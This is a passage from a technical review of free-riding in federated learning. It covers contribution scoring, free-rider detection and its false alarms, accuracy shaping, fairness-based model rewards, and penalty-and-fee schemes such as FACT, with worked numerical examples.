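| B, A, C | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| **Average** | **40** | **40** | **0** |

The measure identifies C as a free-rider. Now suppose B copied A's data. Together they score only 60, because B's records add nothing new. Whichever joins first adds 60 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 30. B receives as much as A, and A loses 10 because B copied its data.

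A participant can also gain by registering twice. If B uses its own data but joins under two names, each identity receives 23.3. B's total rises from 40 to 46.7, and A's falls to 33.3.

The calculation takes a lot of computing because the server needs a score for every possible group. Three participants can form 7 groups, ten can form 1,023, and twenty can form more than a million. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) describes two kinds of shortcut: Monte Carlo methods, which use a random sample instead of every case, and methods that estimate the scores from the participants' updates. It warns that the results are uncertain because both the sampling and the training involve chance. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that all these methods also need individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

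### Cheaper scores

*Secure-CHG* (2026) needs neither retraining nor a separate calculation for every group. It values a group by how close its combined update comes to a target, and derives an exact formula for the Shapley value. The paper also gives more weight to records that the model finds hard. Without that refinement, and with the whole group's update as the target, the value of a group is

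$$v(S) = \lVert G \rVert^2 - \Big\lVert G - \sum_{i \in S} g_i \Big\rVert^2$$

where $g_i$ is participant $i$'s change to the model, multiplied by its share of the average, and $G$ is the sum of all these changes. The Shapley value is then simply $\phi_i = G \cdot g_i$, which is large when a participant's change is large and points the same way as the total.

In the first round of the three clinics' training, the shared weight rose by 1.7, of which A supplied 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.8. The formula gives them 35%, 18% and 47% of the credit. If C repeats the last change in the second round, it supplies 0.34 of the total 0.56 and gets 61% of the credit for doing no work. If C returned the model unchanged instead, it would get nothing. A model with a single weight exaggerates the problem, but successive changes in a larger model also tend to point in similar directions, so repeating the last one earns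 credit there too.

Other scores that take little compute have the same weakness. RFFL, an earlier method, rates participants by how closely their updates match the direction of the group's. When Chen and colleagues compared it with WEF-Defense, it failed in all 40 settings to identify free-riders that repeated the last change. *Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation* (2023) multiplies this similarity by the difference in error between the participant's model and the shared one, so a free-rider has to do well on both measures. Its tests included only one free-rider at a time.

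### A score that needs no test data

Scores such as the Shapley value usually depend on test records, which the server may not have. Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, use only the update to the model's final layer, which turns the network's calculations into a choice between classes. They write this update as a table $M$ with one row for each class, and compute

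$$\rho = \frac{MM^{\top}}{\operatorname{Tr}(MM^{\top})}, \qquad S = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

The $p_j$ are the eigenvalues of $\rho$. They add up to 1, and each is the share of the update's strength in one independent direction. Late in training, each direction corresponds roughly to one class, so the entropy $S$ is higher for a participant whose records cover more classes. It is 2.30 for an update spread evenly over ten classes, 0.69 for one spread evenly over two, and 0.33 for one with 90% of its strength in one class and 10% in another.

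Ukaye and colleagues checked the score against the accuracy each participant reached by training alone. The correlation was between 0.72 and 0.97 for five participants with non-iid photographs in ten classes, 0.82 for six participants with medical images, and only 0.35 for 100 participants with handwriting samples. Combining entropy with a class-by-class comparison between each update and the group's raised the last figure to 0.40.

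The score is not very good at revealing a participant that holds back records. Dividing by $\operatorname{Tr}(MM^{\top})$ removes the size of the update, so two participants with the same mix of classes can score alike even if one uses far more data. When participants differed only in their amount of data, the correlation on the ten-class photographs was 0.81, compared with 0.92 for CGSV, a method that measures similarity to the group's average. Entropy should also favour some fake updates. Random noise gets nearly the highest possible score because it is spread almost evenly over all directions. A participant that sends back the last change in the shared model should also score well, because that change contains everyone's classes.

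Accuracy alone is also an imperfect measure of contribution. A participant that copied another's good dataset would reach the same accuracy as that participant while adding nothing to the group.

### Fooling the scores

Researchers have begun to design fake updates specifically to earn credit. Chen and Li (2026) report that in their paper *Breaking Robustness*, participants sent disguised updates that passed basic checks without improving the model, and in some cases still received contribution scores of about 15% to 20% under common methods. The shared model did not necessarily get worse in the short term, so checking its accuracy would not reliably expose them. Whether such a score is generous depends on the size of the group, since an equal share is 20% among five participants and 10% among ten.

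Participants that do train can also inflate their scores. *ACE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that raised a participant's score without lowering the shared model's accuracy, and none of six countermeasures was adequate. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) studied networks in which participants exchange models directly and help to score each other. With iid data and no protection, attackers multiplied their scores by up to 4 under the paper's own scoring method and up to 8 under an earlier one. With non-iid data, the multiple reached 159. The paper's defence identified every attacker that acted alone, with no false alarms, but its effect on honest participants' scores is unknown.

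*On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2025) shows that contribution scores can change significantly, even when nobody cheats, if the server replaces simple averaging with a more advanced way of combining updates. A participant's reward may therefore depend on a technical choice unrelated to its data.

### Audits by other participants

*PASS* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) has the participants check one another's updates, since they have test data even if the server doesn't. Each participant adds a little noise to its update, removes most of the values at random to save bandwidth, and sends the rest. In the next round, the server sends everyone's updates to all the participants. Each participant tests the others' updates on its own records and reports how much accuracy changes. The server averages these reports, combines them with earlier scores, and expels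 anyone whose combined score is below a cut-off.

Wang and colleagues tested the scheme with ten honest participants and 1, 5, 15 or 20 free-riders. The free-riders in the main tests trained on images of digits, while the honest participants trained on photographs. The table gives the averages for different cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Free-riders expelled | Honest participants expelled |
|---|---|---|
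| Strictest | 100% | 75% |
| Strict | 100% | 56% |
| Middle | 90% | 34% |
| Lenient (chosen) | 85% | 23% |
| Most lenient | 55% | 16% |

With 20 free-riders, the strictest cut-off expelled all the honest participants too, and the most lenient one expelled no free-riders at all.

Wang and colleagues' main result is that PASS expels 100% of free-riders and 20% of honest participants when it prunes 90% of the values. They picked that level as the best compromise after trying different levels of pruning at the chosen cut-off. Averaged across all the levels they tried, PASS expelled 80% of free-riders and 21% of honest participants. They note that the older methods they compared could also catch nearly all free-riders, but with even more false alarms.

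Audits require a lot of trust among participants. Each participant receives its competitors' updates, protected only by noise and pruning. A competitor could also falsely report that a rival's update is bad. In a group of 30 with 20 free-riders, 20 of the 29 auditors scoring an honest participant would have no useful data to test on.

### Hidden test tasks

The server can also set tasks for which it already knows what a good result looks like. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FLET*, build such test tasks from reference datasets and mix them with real training tasks without telling participants which is which. The server can then detect and penalize a free-rider that fakes its answer to a test task. Guo and colleagues model this as a game in which only the server knows each task's type, and it can announce task requirements selectively to mislead free-riders. They derive the equilibria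 and report that the scheme suppressed free-riding in experiments.

The server doesn't need to test very often. Suppose one task in ten is a test, and the server notices 95% of faked test answers. A participant that fakes everything then has a 9.5% chance of being caught in each round, a 63% chance within 10 rounds, and a 95% chance within 30. A participant that fakes only one task in five would take about five times as long to catch.

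The tests work only if participants cannot recognize them. Hiding them is probably easier when the server runs many unrelated tasks than when a few hospitals train one model for months. Each shared model is normally similar to the one before, so a hospital that suddenly received an unfamiliar model could guess that it was a test.

### When most accusations are wrong

A detector that seems accurate can still accuse mostly honest participants, if free-riders are rare. Suppose a group of 20 contains one free-rider, and the server catches 95% of free-riders and wrongly flags 5% of honest participants. On average it flags 0.95 free-riders and $19 \times 0.05 = 0.95$ honest participants, so half of those it flags are honest. The share depends heavily on the number of free-riders and the rate of false alarms:

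| Free-riders among 20 | False alarms | Share of flagged participants that are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 1% | 17% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% |

The 20% in the top row is the false-alarm rate that Wang and colleagues reported for PASS. At that rate, a group of 20 would expel about four honest participants along with its one free-rider.

If the server checks every round and has a 5% chance each time of wrongly flagging an honest participant, that participant has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 rounds. The server could instead act only after flagging someone in at least ten of the 50 rounds. If the errors were independent, an honest participant would reach ten flags only about once in 6,000 projects, while a free-rider flagged 95% of the time would reach ten in about 11 rounds.

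But the errors often aren't independent, because an honest participant with unusual data may look suspicious for the same reason every round. Nakamura's worst result was an average F1 score of 0.86 on non-iid census records, and one of the five runs accounted for nearly all of the loss. In that run, the server kept flagging an honest participant whose counts happened to resemble the simulated fake. Chen and colleagues also found a narrower range of workable cut-offs with non-iid data.

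Contribution scores can lead to the same mistake. Suppose the server tests the three clinics' model only on patients like those of A and B, for whom the best shared weight is 3.25. Including clinic C moves the weight to 4.4, which worsens the test result, so C's score could be negative. But if the server expelled C, the model would be poor for C's patients, whose best weight is 9, and the server would lose the records that are hardest to replace.

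### Participants that adapt

Free-riders can study any published detector. Adding noise defeats a search for identical updates, repeating the last change defeats RFFL, and training honestly for two rounds defeats WEF-Defense. Chen and colleagues tested their own method against an adaptive free-rider and it still worked, but that free-rider only added noise at each training step to imitate the counts of honest participants.

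Nakamura's method makes it harder for a free-rider to adapt. With little noise, its counts resemble the simulated fake, and with a lot of noise, they differ from the group's. A free-rider could get around this by training honestly for a few rounds, learning what its honest counts look like, and then inventing similar ones. Nakamura suggests that the server could check a randomly chosen layer, so that the free-rider would have to prepare counts for many layers. For a large model, that might take more work than honest training.

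This would be a good result, since the server needs only to make cheating more work than contributing. But a free-rider could train on 100 of its 20,000 records instead of imitating full training, which would produce real counts for every layer with a small fraction of the computation. None of the tests of STD-DAGMM, WEF-Defense or Nakamura's method included a participant like this.

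## Can free-riders be given a worse model?

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that accuracy shaping, which ties the quality of each participant's copy of the model to what it sent, removes the reason to free-ride in their game. Under this rule, the ten participants in the earlier example collect about 261,000 records instead of 10,000. But they gain nothing from the extra work, and the rule works only if the server knows how much data each participant sent and what it cost to collect.

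### How accuracy shaping works

The server announces the rule before anyone collects data. If participant $i$ sends $m_i$ records and the whole group sends $M$, the participant receives a model with accuracy

$$\begin{cases} a(m_i) & \text{if } m_i \le m_i^* \\ a(m_i^*) + (c_i + \varepsilon)(m_i - m_i^*) & \text{if } m_i^* \le m_i \le m_i^{\max} \\ a(M) & \text{if } m_i \ge m_i^{\max} \end{cases}$$

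A participant that contributes no more than $m_i^*$ records, the number it would collect alone, gets only the accuracy that its own records would give. The server offers no extra accuracy in this range because the participant would collect that many records without an incentive.

Beyond $m_i^*$, another record would improve the participant's own model by less than the record costs. The server uses the other participants' records to make up the difference, so that each further record improves the model the participant receives by the record's cost, $c_i$, plus a small bonus, $\varepsilon$. This continues up to $m_i^{\max}$, where the promised accuracy equals that of the model trained on everyone's records. The server has no better model to give, so collecting more records is no longer worth the cost.

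In the example, each of ten participants pays 0.000001 per record and would collect 10,000 alone. The table shows what one of them gets if the other nine each send 26,100 and the bonus is negligible:

| Records sent | Accuracy from its own records | Accuracy received | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.922 | 0.922 | 0.917 |
| 10,000 | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.920 |
| 15,000 | 0.934 | 0.935 | 0.920 |
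| 20,000 | 0.936 | 0.940 | 0.920 |
| 26,100 | 0.938 | 0.946 | 0.920 |
| 30,000 | 0.938 | 0.946 | 0.916 |

A participant's utility stays level between 10,000 and 26,100 records, so the bonus is its reason to send more. A real server would probably have to offer a noticeable bonus. If the bonus is a tenth of a record's cost, each participant sends about 24,500 records and its utility rises to 0.9215.

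In equilibrium, all ten participants send 26,100 records and receive the full model. The server never has to degrade a copy, so none of the model's value is wasted. But participants have to believe the threat. Once the records are in, degrading a copy hurts its recipient without benefiting the server, so a lenient server might not do it, and participants who expected this would send fewer records. Karimireddy and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the server always follows its announced rule.

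They also prove that no other rule could collect more records without leaving someone worse off than training alone or promising more accuracy than the pooled records can give. Two participants would each send 20,000 records, twice what they would collect alone. In a very large group, each would send almost 30,000, because at that point the promised accuracy reaches 0.95, the best possible.

### Who gets the benefit

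The rule collects the most data, but it is not the best outcome for the participants:

| | Records each | Accuracy | Summed utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 10,000 | 0.930 | 9.20 |
| Shared model, each chooses for itself | 1,000 | 0.930 | 9.29 |
| Best for the group | 4,640 | 0.941 | 9.36 |
| Accuracy shaping | 26,100 | 0.946 | 9.20 |

Each participant ends up with a utility of 0.92, the same as it had alone, because the cost of 16,100 more records cancels out the gain in accuracy. The whole benefit goes to the people who use the model. If the participants are car companies, for example, passengers get safer cars. The companies would do better under ordinary sharing, despite the free-riding, so they have no reason to propose accuracy shaping, but a regulator that cares about safety does.

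A server could also withhold the full model to maximize the participants' benefit rather than the amount of data it collects. Suppose it gave the full model to anyone who sent at least 4,640 records, and gave everyone else a model only as accurate as their own records would produce. It would then be an equilibrium for all ten participants to send 4,640 records, which is the best outcome for the group and gives each a utility of 0.936.

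Karimireddy and colleagues also consider whether their rule discourages participants from finding cheaper ways to collect data. A participant with lower costs has to send more records before it receives any help, and each record after that earns it less accuracy. But its utility still equals what it would get alone, which rises as costs fall. Halving the cost per record raises utility from 0.920 to 0.926.

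Accuracy shaping can also make a group take on a task that is too expensive for any one member. In the earlier example, ten participants with a shared model collected nothing. With accuracy shaping, there is an equilibrium in which they collect 7.7 million records and reach an accuracy of 0.77. This requires at least three participants. Collecting nothing is also still an equilibrium, because the server cannot reward anyone if nobody else has sent records. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the server could prevent this by promising to supply some records itself.

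### When the server does not know the costs

The rule depends on $c_i$, and participants have a reason to exaggerate it. If one of the ten convinces the server that each record costs it twice the true amount, it can send 16,900 records instead of 26,100 and still get the full model, which raises its utility to 0.929. Underestimating the cost is worse for the group. If the server believes that a record costs half the true amount, the accuracy it offers does not justify the cost of contributing more, and the participant sends only the 10,000 records it would have collected alone.

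Karimireddy and colleagues derive a rule for a server that knows only that each participant's cost is either low or high, and how likely each is. The server offers two deals, designed so that each type of participant prefers the one meant for it. To stop low-cost participants from taking the deal meant for high-cost ones, the server asks for fewer records in that deal and gives a worse model in return.

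Suppose five participants pay 0.000001 per record, the other five pay twice as much, and the server thinks the two costs are equally likely:

| | Server knows the costs | Server does not know the costs |
|---|---|---|
| Records from each low-cost participant | 25,700 | 25,100 |
| Records from each high-cost participant | 16,700 | 7,800 |
| Accuracy that high-cost participants receive | 0.946 | 0.928 |
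| Total records | 212,000 | 164,000 |

The group loses more than a fifth of its records. High-cost participants also receive a worse model although they have done nothing wrong, so the server now carries out its threat. Their utility is the same as if they had trained alone.

If low-cost participants are rare, the best rule is for the server to ask them for fewer records than it could induce them to send, and to let them keep some of the benefit. Economists call the benefit these participants keep an information rent, because they earn it by knowing something the server doesn't.

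### Rewards in proportion to contribution

Karimireddy and colleagues ask how to make participants collect more data. Other researchers start with participants that already have data and ask what model each of them deserves. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, set out four conditions for a fair answer:

- A participant whose data would not improve any group's model gets a worthless model.
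- Two participants whose data would improve every group's model equally get equally good models.
- If one participant's data would help some groups more than another's, and would help none less, it gets a better model.
- A participant that makes its data more useful to a group gets a better model than before, if nothing else changes and a better model is available.

The Shapley value meets all four, but it was designed for dividing up something like money, where the shares have to add up to the total. Models can be copied, so the server can give the top contributor the full model and scale the others' rewards to match. If $\phi_i$ is participant $i$'s Shapley value, $\phi^*$ the highest in the group and $v_N$ the value of the full model, participant $i$ receives a model of value

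$$r_i = \left(\frac{\phi_i}{\phi^*}\right)^{\rho} v_N$$

With $\rho = 1$, rewards are proportional to contributions. Lower values of $\rho$ bring everyone closer to the full model.

Sim and colleagues give an example in which proportional rewards drive a participant away. One participant's data is worth 7 alone, another's is worth 5, and together they are worth 8. The Shapley values are 5 and 3, so the rewards depend on $\rho$ as follows:

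| $\rho$ | First participant's model | Second participant's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 5.05 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6.2 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 |

With $\rho = 1$, the second participant gets a model worth less than the one it could train alone, so the scheme is not individually rational. Lowering $\rho$ to about 0.92 or below makes it individually rational. With $\rho = 0$, everyone gets the full model, which gives the highest total value but no longer rewards anyone for contributing more. A low enough $\rho$ also ensures that no subset of participants would do better by forming its own group.

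To produce a model of a given value, the server adds random noise to the other participants' data before training and leaves the recipient's own data untouched. With no noise, the recipient gets the full model, and with unlimited noise, it gets the equivalent of a model trained on its own data alone. Since the model already uses the recipient's data at full quality, the recipient cannot repair it by training on that data again. Adjusting the noise is also much easier than searching for a subset of records that gives the right quality.

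Sim and colleagues measure a dataset's value by how much it reduces uncertainty about the model's weights, so participants do not have to agree on test records. Agreement may be impossible if, for example, one hospital cares most about predictions for female patients and another about young ones. But in tests with three participants, using data on the progression of diabetes in 442 patients and on Californian house prices, about 15% of the models given as rewards predicted worse than the participant's own model, even though they scored higher on this measure. The method also requires everyone to send raw data to a trusted centre.

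#### Equal gains between pairs

*A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) criticizes Shapley-based rewards because they can let one participant gain more from another than the other gains in return. It adds a condition, balanced reciprocity, under which any two participants gain equally from each other's presence. In the example above, the first participant gets 8 and the second gets 6, so each gains 1 by working with the other, and nobody has to choose a value for $\rho$.

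With more participants, no single $\rho$ can in general make every pair gain equally from each other. Suppose three participants' data is worth 1, 2 and 3, and the value of any group is the sum of its members' values. Proportional rewards are 2, 4 and 6. Without the third participant, the first would get 1.5, so it gains 0.5 from the third. Without the first, the third would get 5, so it gains 1 from the first. Balanced reciprocity gives rewards of 3, 5 and 6. Under this rule, the first would get 2 without the third, and the third would get 5 without the first, so each gains 1 from the other.

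Filter and colleagues prove that only one set of rewards satisfies their condition if at least one member of every group gets the full model and outsiders get only what their own data is worth. These rewards are always individually rational, but a newcomer can make an existing member worse off. In their example with four participants, the second participant's reward falls from 7 to 5 when the first joins, because the others need the second less. The second would then have good reason to keep the first out. The calculation also requires a value for every possible group, as the exact Shapley value does. The paper has no experiments.

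### Worse updates during training

Since participants can keep the weights they receive in each round, two methods ration quality while training is still going on.

In the first, by Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, the server scores each participant by how closely the direction of its update matches that of the group's combined update. It then sends each participant the combined update with some of the smallest changes set to zero. The share of the changes that participant $i$ receives is

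$$\frac{\tanh(\beta r_i)}{\max_j \tanh(\beta r_j)}$$

where $r_i$ is its score, smoothed over the rounds. The function $\tanh$ rises almost in a straight line at first and then levels off at 1, so a larger $\beta$ makes the shares more equal. The top scorer always gets the whole update.

Xu and colleagues tried this with five participants that each had 600 images of handwritten digits. Three of them had wrong labels on some of their images:

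| Wrong labels | Average share of the update withheld |
|---|---|
| None (two participants) | 1.1% and 3.5% |
| 20% | 34.9% |
| 40% | 67.6% |
| 60% | 83.0% |

Participants with more wrong labels ended up with models that were further from the server's and had higher losses. Larger experiments covered images and text, with 5 to 20 participants. In every setting, participants' final accuracies had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the accuracies they reached alone.

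The method also gave higher accuracy than federated averaging in most settings, but the reported figures may be a poor measure of the shared model's quality. When ten participants had images of different numbers of digits, average accuracy was 74% with the new method and 53% with both federated averaging and training alone. The best participant under federated averaging reached 93%, which is odd because federated averaging gives everyone the same model.

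Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, found that some participants' models stopped converging when the server withheld parts of each update. They also worry that a participant with poor data will get a poor model, fall further behind and leave, so the others will lose its contribution. In their method, the server varies how often a participant receives the latest model instead of how much of it.

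Training has two stages. In the first, everyone gets the same model while the server estimates contributions, until a statistical test shows that the estimates have settled. This stage was about a fifth as long as the second in the experiments. In the second stage, the server makes a fixed number of random draws each round and sends the latest model to the participants drawn. Participants with higher contribution scores are more likely to be drawn. With four draws per round, a participant with a 20% chance in each draw gets the latest model about every 1.7 rounds, one with a 5% chance about every 5.4 rounds, and one with a 1% chance about every 25 rounds.

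Everyone who keeps taking part eventually catches up, because the shared model changes less and less toward the end of training. Lin and colleagues tested this with 30 participants on several tasks, including images of tissue related to colorectal cancer. They added noise to between 0% and 90% of each participant's images. The table shows accuracy averaged over all of training, which is one reason it is low. Fairness is the correlation between the noise in participants' data and their loss, so it is higher when participants with worse data get worse results.

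| Method | Average accuracy | Lowest participant's accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 20.2% | 13.1% | – |
| Federated averaging | 25.5% | 25.0% | 0.14 |
| Withholding parts of updates | 15.4% | 15.3% | 0.42 |
| Sending the model less often | 30.2% | 29.8% | 0.56 |

With the new method, the least accurate participant was within half a percentage point of the average and did more than twice as well as the weakest participant that trained alone. The fairness score shows that participants ranked roughly in the order of their contributions, not that they differed much. Such a small penalty would hardly deter free-riding, especially as a patient free-rider ends up with the full model anyway.

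### Unlike data and payments

Karimireddy and colleagues assume that data are iid, that participants send the records themselves, and that each extra percentage point of accuracy is worth the same. Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution*, relax all three assumptions in a scheme called RealFM. Participants send updates instead of records, and each has its own accuracy curve. The value of a model with accuracy $a$ can also rise steeply, for example as

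$$\phi(a) = \frac{1}{(1-a)^2} - 1$$

On this curve, an improvement from 48% to 49% is worth 0.15, and one from 98% to 99% is worth 7,500.

The rule has the same three parts as accuracy shaping, with the middle one adjusted for the new value curve. The server also keeps a fixed share of its gain from the model and pays out the rest at a rate per record, for each record beyond the number the participant would have used alone. Because the rate depends on how good the final model is, participants learn it only after training.

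Bornstein and colleagues tested RealFM with 16 simulated devices on handwritten digits and small photographs. Devices contributed up to four orders of magnitude more data than under a version that valued accuracy linearly, and the server's utility was up to five orders of magnitude higher. Much of this gap probably comes from RealFM's steeper value curve rather than its incentives. With that curve and the same costs, a participant in the ten-participant example would collect about 6 million records alone instead of 10,000. The curve values a model with an accuracy of 0.93 at 203 instead of 0.93, so the cost of collecting records is very small by comparison.

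The scheme has two more serious problems. Participants have to tell the server their costs and how much they value accuracy, and nothing stops them from lying. The server also degrades only the final copy, so a free-rider can keep the copy from the previous round.

RealFM also requires the shared model to be better for each participant than the one that participant could train alone. Bornstein and colleagues say that this held in all their experiments but could fail if one participant's data differ greatly from the rest. Clinic C in the first section is in this position. It does not want the shared model, so the prospect of a worse copy is no threat to it.

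### Copies from other participants

A participant that receives a degraded model could ask another for the full one. In the ten-participant example, someone who sends no records and gets a copy from a friend has a utility of 0.946 instead of 0.920, and the friend loses nothing by sharing. Two participants could also register as one, send 26,100 records between them and both use the result, which would raise each participant's utility to 0.933. If enough participants did this, free-riding would return. Karimireddy and colleagues rule out exchanges between participants by assumption.

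Competitors have less reason to help each other, so the risk that a participant will share the better model is probably greatest in groups whose members get on well. A contract can forbid sharing, but a leaked model may be hard to trace. Under the design described in the first section, each participant holds only a slice of the network, so nobody would have a full copy to leak. However, the participants could use the model only together.

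If the server degrades models by adding separate random noise to each participant's copy, two participants can average their copies and cancel part of the noise. When the noise is the same size in both copies, averaging reduces it by 29%. Withholding the smallest changes in an update is safer. Everything a weak contributor receives is also in the stronger contributors' updates, so two weak contributors who compare updates learn no more than the stronger of them already had.

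### The cost of separate models

Training a separate model for every participant would multiply the server's work, but most methods avoid this. Under accuracy shaping with known costs, everyone receives the same model in equilibrium. Xu and colleagues' server trains one model and sends participants different parts of each update. The extra computing took at most 0.4 times as long as training, compared with up to 141 times for a method that scored contributions by testing models for many groups of participants. The server can also give weaker contributors a smaller part of the network, an approach that *CoRe-Fed* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work.

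The remaining drawback is that some participants get a worse model, which is a larger problem when those models make decisions about people.

### The small hospital

Suppose one of the ten participants is a hospital with only 2,000 suitable patients. It sends all their records, and the other nine participants send 26,100 each. Accuracy shaping gives the hospital a model with an accuracy of 0.905 instead of the full model, which would have 0.946. About 95 of every 1,000 patients would then get a wrong result, rather than 54.

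The hospital is no worse off than if it had trained alone, so the scheme is still individually rational. But the threat serves no purpose here, because it is meant to make participants collect more records and this hospital has no more to collect. The server could give it the full model and nobody would send fewer records, provided the server could tell that the hospital really had only 2,000 patients. Otherwise larger hospitals would claim to be small.

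Methods with an adjustable setting, such as $\rho$ or $\beta$, let a group choose how much weaker contributors lose, but the setting doesn't distinguish members who have little data from those who withhold it. A hospital that has only 2,000 records and one that withholds 18,000 of its 20,000 contribute the same amount and get the same model. To treat them differently, the group has to find out how much data each member could contribute and set that member's threshold accordingly.

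### Measuring what participants send

All these schemes reward a measured contribution, so a participant that can fake the measurement gets a good model without doing the work. Karimireddy and colleagues leave fake data as an open problem. Under their rule, a participant that collects 10,000 records and invents another 16,100 gets the full model unless the server notices. Sim and colleagues also assume that participants are honest, as do Xu and colleagues and, in their main results, Lin and colleagues.

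Xu and colleagues' score depends on the direction of an update, so a free-rider could exploit it by repeating the last change in the shared model. The free-rider would then receive nearly the whole combined update and could use it to make a convincing fake in the next round. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) separately criticizes such scores for assuming that contributions simply add up. Two participants with the same data would then both get full credit, even though the second adds nothing.

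*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) looks for rewards that are fair and give participants no reason to alter their data. It assumes that each participant submits only one dataset and cannot gain by posing as several participants. The Shapley value alone does not prevent such gains.

Measurement errors can also penalize honest participants. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, the participant with the best data got a low score at first, and the server took some rounds to correct it. Lin and colleagues try to prevent this with a first stage in which everyone gets the same model until the estimates settle. But free-riders get that model too, and it is already fairly good by the end of the stage.

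## Can payments, penalties or repeated dealings deter free-riding?

Instead of giving free-riders a worse model, the server can charge participants that contribute too little, pay those that contribute more, or shut out those that have cheated before. In mathematical models, all three can deter free-riding. But the server needs a reliable measure of contributions, and in most schemes it also needs to know what contributing costs each participant. The threat of being shut out works only while participants still want something from future rounds.

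### A penalty for using too few records

In *FACT or Fiction* (2024), Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues designed a scheme called FACT that aims to make participants use as many records as they would alone, even if they can lie about their costs. RealFM, described in the previous section, relied on participants to report their costs honestly.

A participant in FACT wants to minimize its total loss, which is the error of its model plus the cost of its records. If it trains alone on $m$ records that cost $c$ each, its total loss is

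$$\ell(m) = \frac{K}{m} + cm, \qquad K = \frac{\gamma\sigma^2 L}{2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $\sigma^2$ measures the randomness in training, and $L$ measures how sharply the error curves. The participant's best choice is to use $m^* = \sqrt{K/c}$ records. With $K = 1$ and $c = 0.0001$, it uses 100 records, and its total loss is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

If the other members of a group use $S$ records in total, the error falls to $K/(m+S)$, and the participant does best by using $100 - S$ records of its own, or none if $S$ is 100 or more. For example, if the others use 60 records, the participant uses 40.

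Now suppose the others supply 900. A participant that uses 99 records instead of 100 saves 0.0001 and adds only about 0.000001 to the error, so it gains $g = 0.000099$. The penalty cancels this gain:

$$P(m) = \lambda\left(m^* - m + \frac{g}{2\lambda}\right)^2$$

At $m^*$, the penalty rises by $g$ for each record the participant leaves out. The server sets the harshness, $\lambda$, so that a participant that meets its target keeps a chosen share of what it gains by joining. With a share of 90%, the numbers are:

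| Records used | Error | Cost of records | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0011 | 0 | 0.0380 | 0.0391 |
| 50 | 0.0011 | 0.0050 | 0.0127 | 0.0187 |
| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 | 0.0009 | **0.0119** |
| 150 | 0.0010 | 0.0150 | 0.0028 | 0.0187 |

Using 100 records is again the best choice. A participant that uses none has nearly twice the total loss it would have alone, so it would do better to leave.

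The penalty greatly increases the amount of data but doesn't make the participants better off. If ten participants free-ride with 10 records each, each has a total loss of 0.0110, slightly less than the 0.0119 with the penalty in the table. The best outcome for the group would be about 32 records each, with a total loss of 0.0063. As with accuracy shaping, the benefit of the extra data goes to the people who use the model.

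### Why participants would lie about their costs

The server calculates each participant's target from the cost it declares. If one of the ten claims that its records cost 0.0004 each, four times the true amount, the server sets its target at only 50 records and bases the penalty on that target. The participant then does best by using 57 records, which cuts its total loss from 0.0119 to 0.0069.

FACT adds a fee and a competition. Each participant pays the fee before training. The fee and the penalty together equal everything the participant gains from the others' records, which is 0.009 in the example. The participant's total loss is then 0.02, the same as if it had trained alone, so its best choice is again 100 records, whatever cost it declared.

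The server gives the money back through the competition. After training, it sorts the participants at random into groups of three and compares their declared costs. The one in the middle wins about three times the average fee that the others paid. A participant's own fee doesn't affect its prize, so all it can influence is its chance of winning, which is

$$2F(1-F)$$

where $F$ is the share of participants with a lower declared cost. The chance is highest, at one half, for a participant that declares the median cost.

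Bornstein and colleagues assume that participants know nothing about each other's costs, so each believes its own cost is the median. Under that belief, honesty gives the best chance of winning. But the belief is wrong for most participants, because only one member of each group can win. A large hospital that knows its costs are in the lowest tenth has an 18% chance of winning if it is honest and a 50% chance if it declares the median.

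Such a lie would win the hospital more prizes but would not let it use fewer records, because the fee still takes away whatever it gains from the others' data. The fee therefore does more than the competition to prevent free-riding. The drawback is that participants can no longer count on gaining from joining. In the example, a winner receives about 0.022, which more than covers its total loss, while everyone else ends up exactly as well off as they would have been alone. If a third of the participants win, the average total loss is 0.0127.

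### What the experiments on FACT tested

Sixteen participants trained models on small photographs (3,125 per participant) and handwritten digits (3,750 per participant), with iid and non-iid data. FACT cut their average total loss by a factor of up to three on the photographs and four on the digits. In another test, ten simulated hospitals trained a model to diagnose skin lesions, and their total loss fell by 66%.

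These figures compare FACT with training alone. Ordinary federated averaging did even better when every participant used all its data, but Bornstein and colleagues argue that real participants wouldn't do so. They also set the costs so that each participant's best choice was the number of images it already had.

In the test of honesty, participants gained most by declaring their true costs. But the researchers drew the competing costs from a bell curve centred on each participant's own cost, which made every participant's cost the median. The experiment therefore couldn't test the assumption on which honesty depends.

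The scheme also assumes that participants have iid data and don't collude, and that the server is honest and can collect the fees. Most importantly, it assumes that the server knows how many records each participant used. A participant that declares 100 records but trains on 10 avoids the penalty.

### Contracts and auctions

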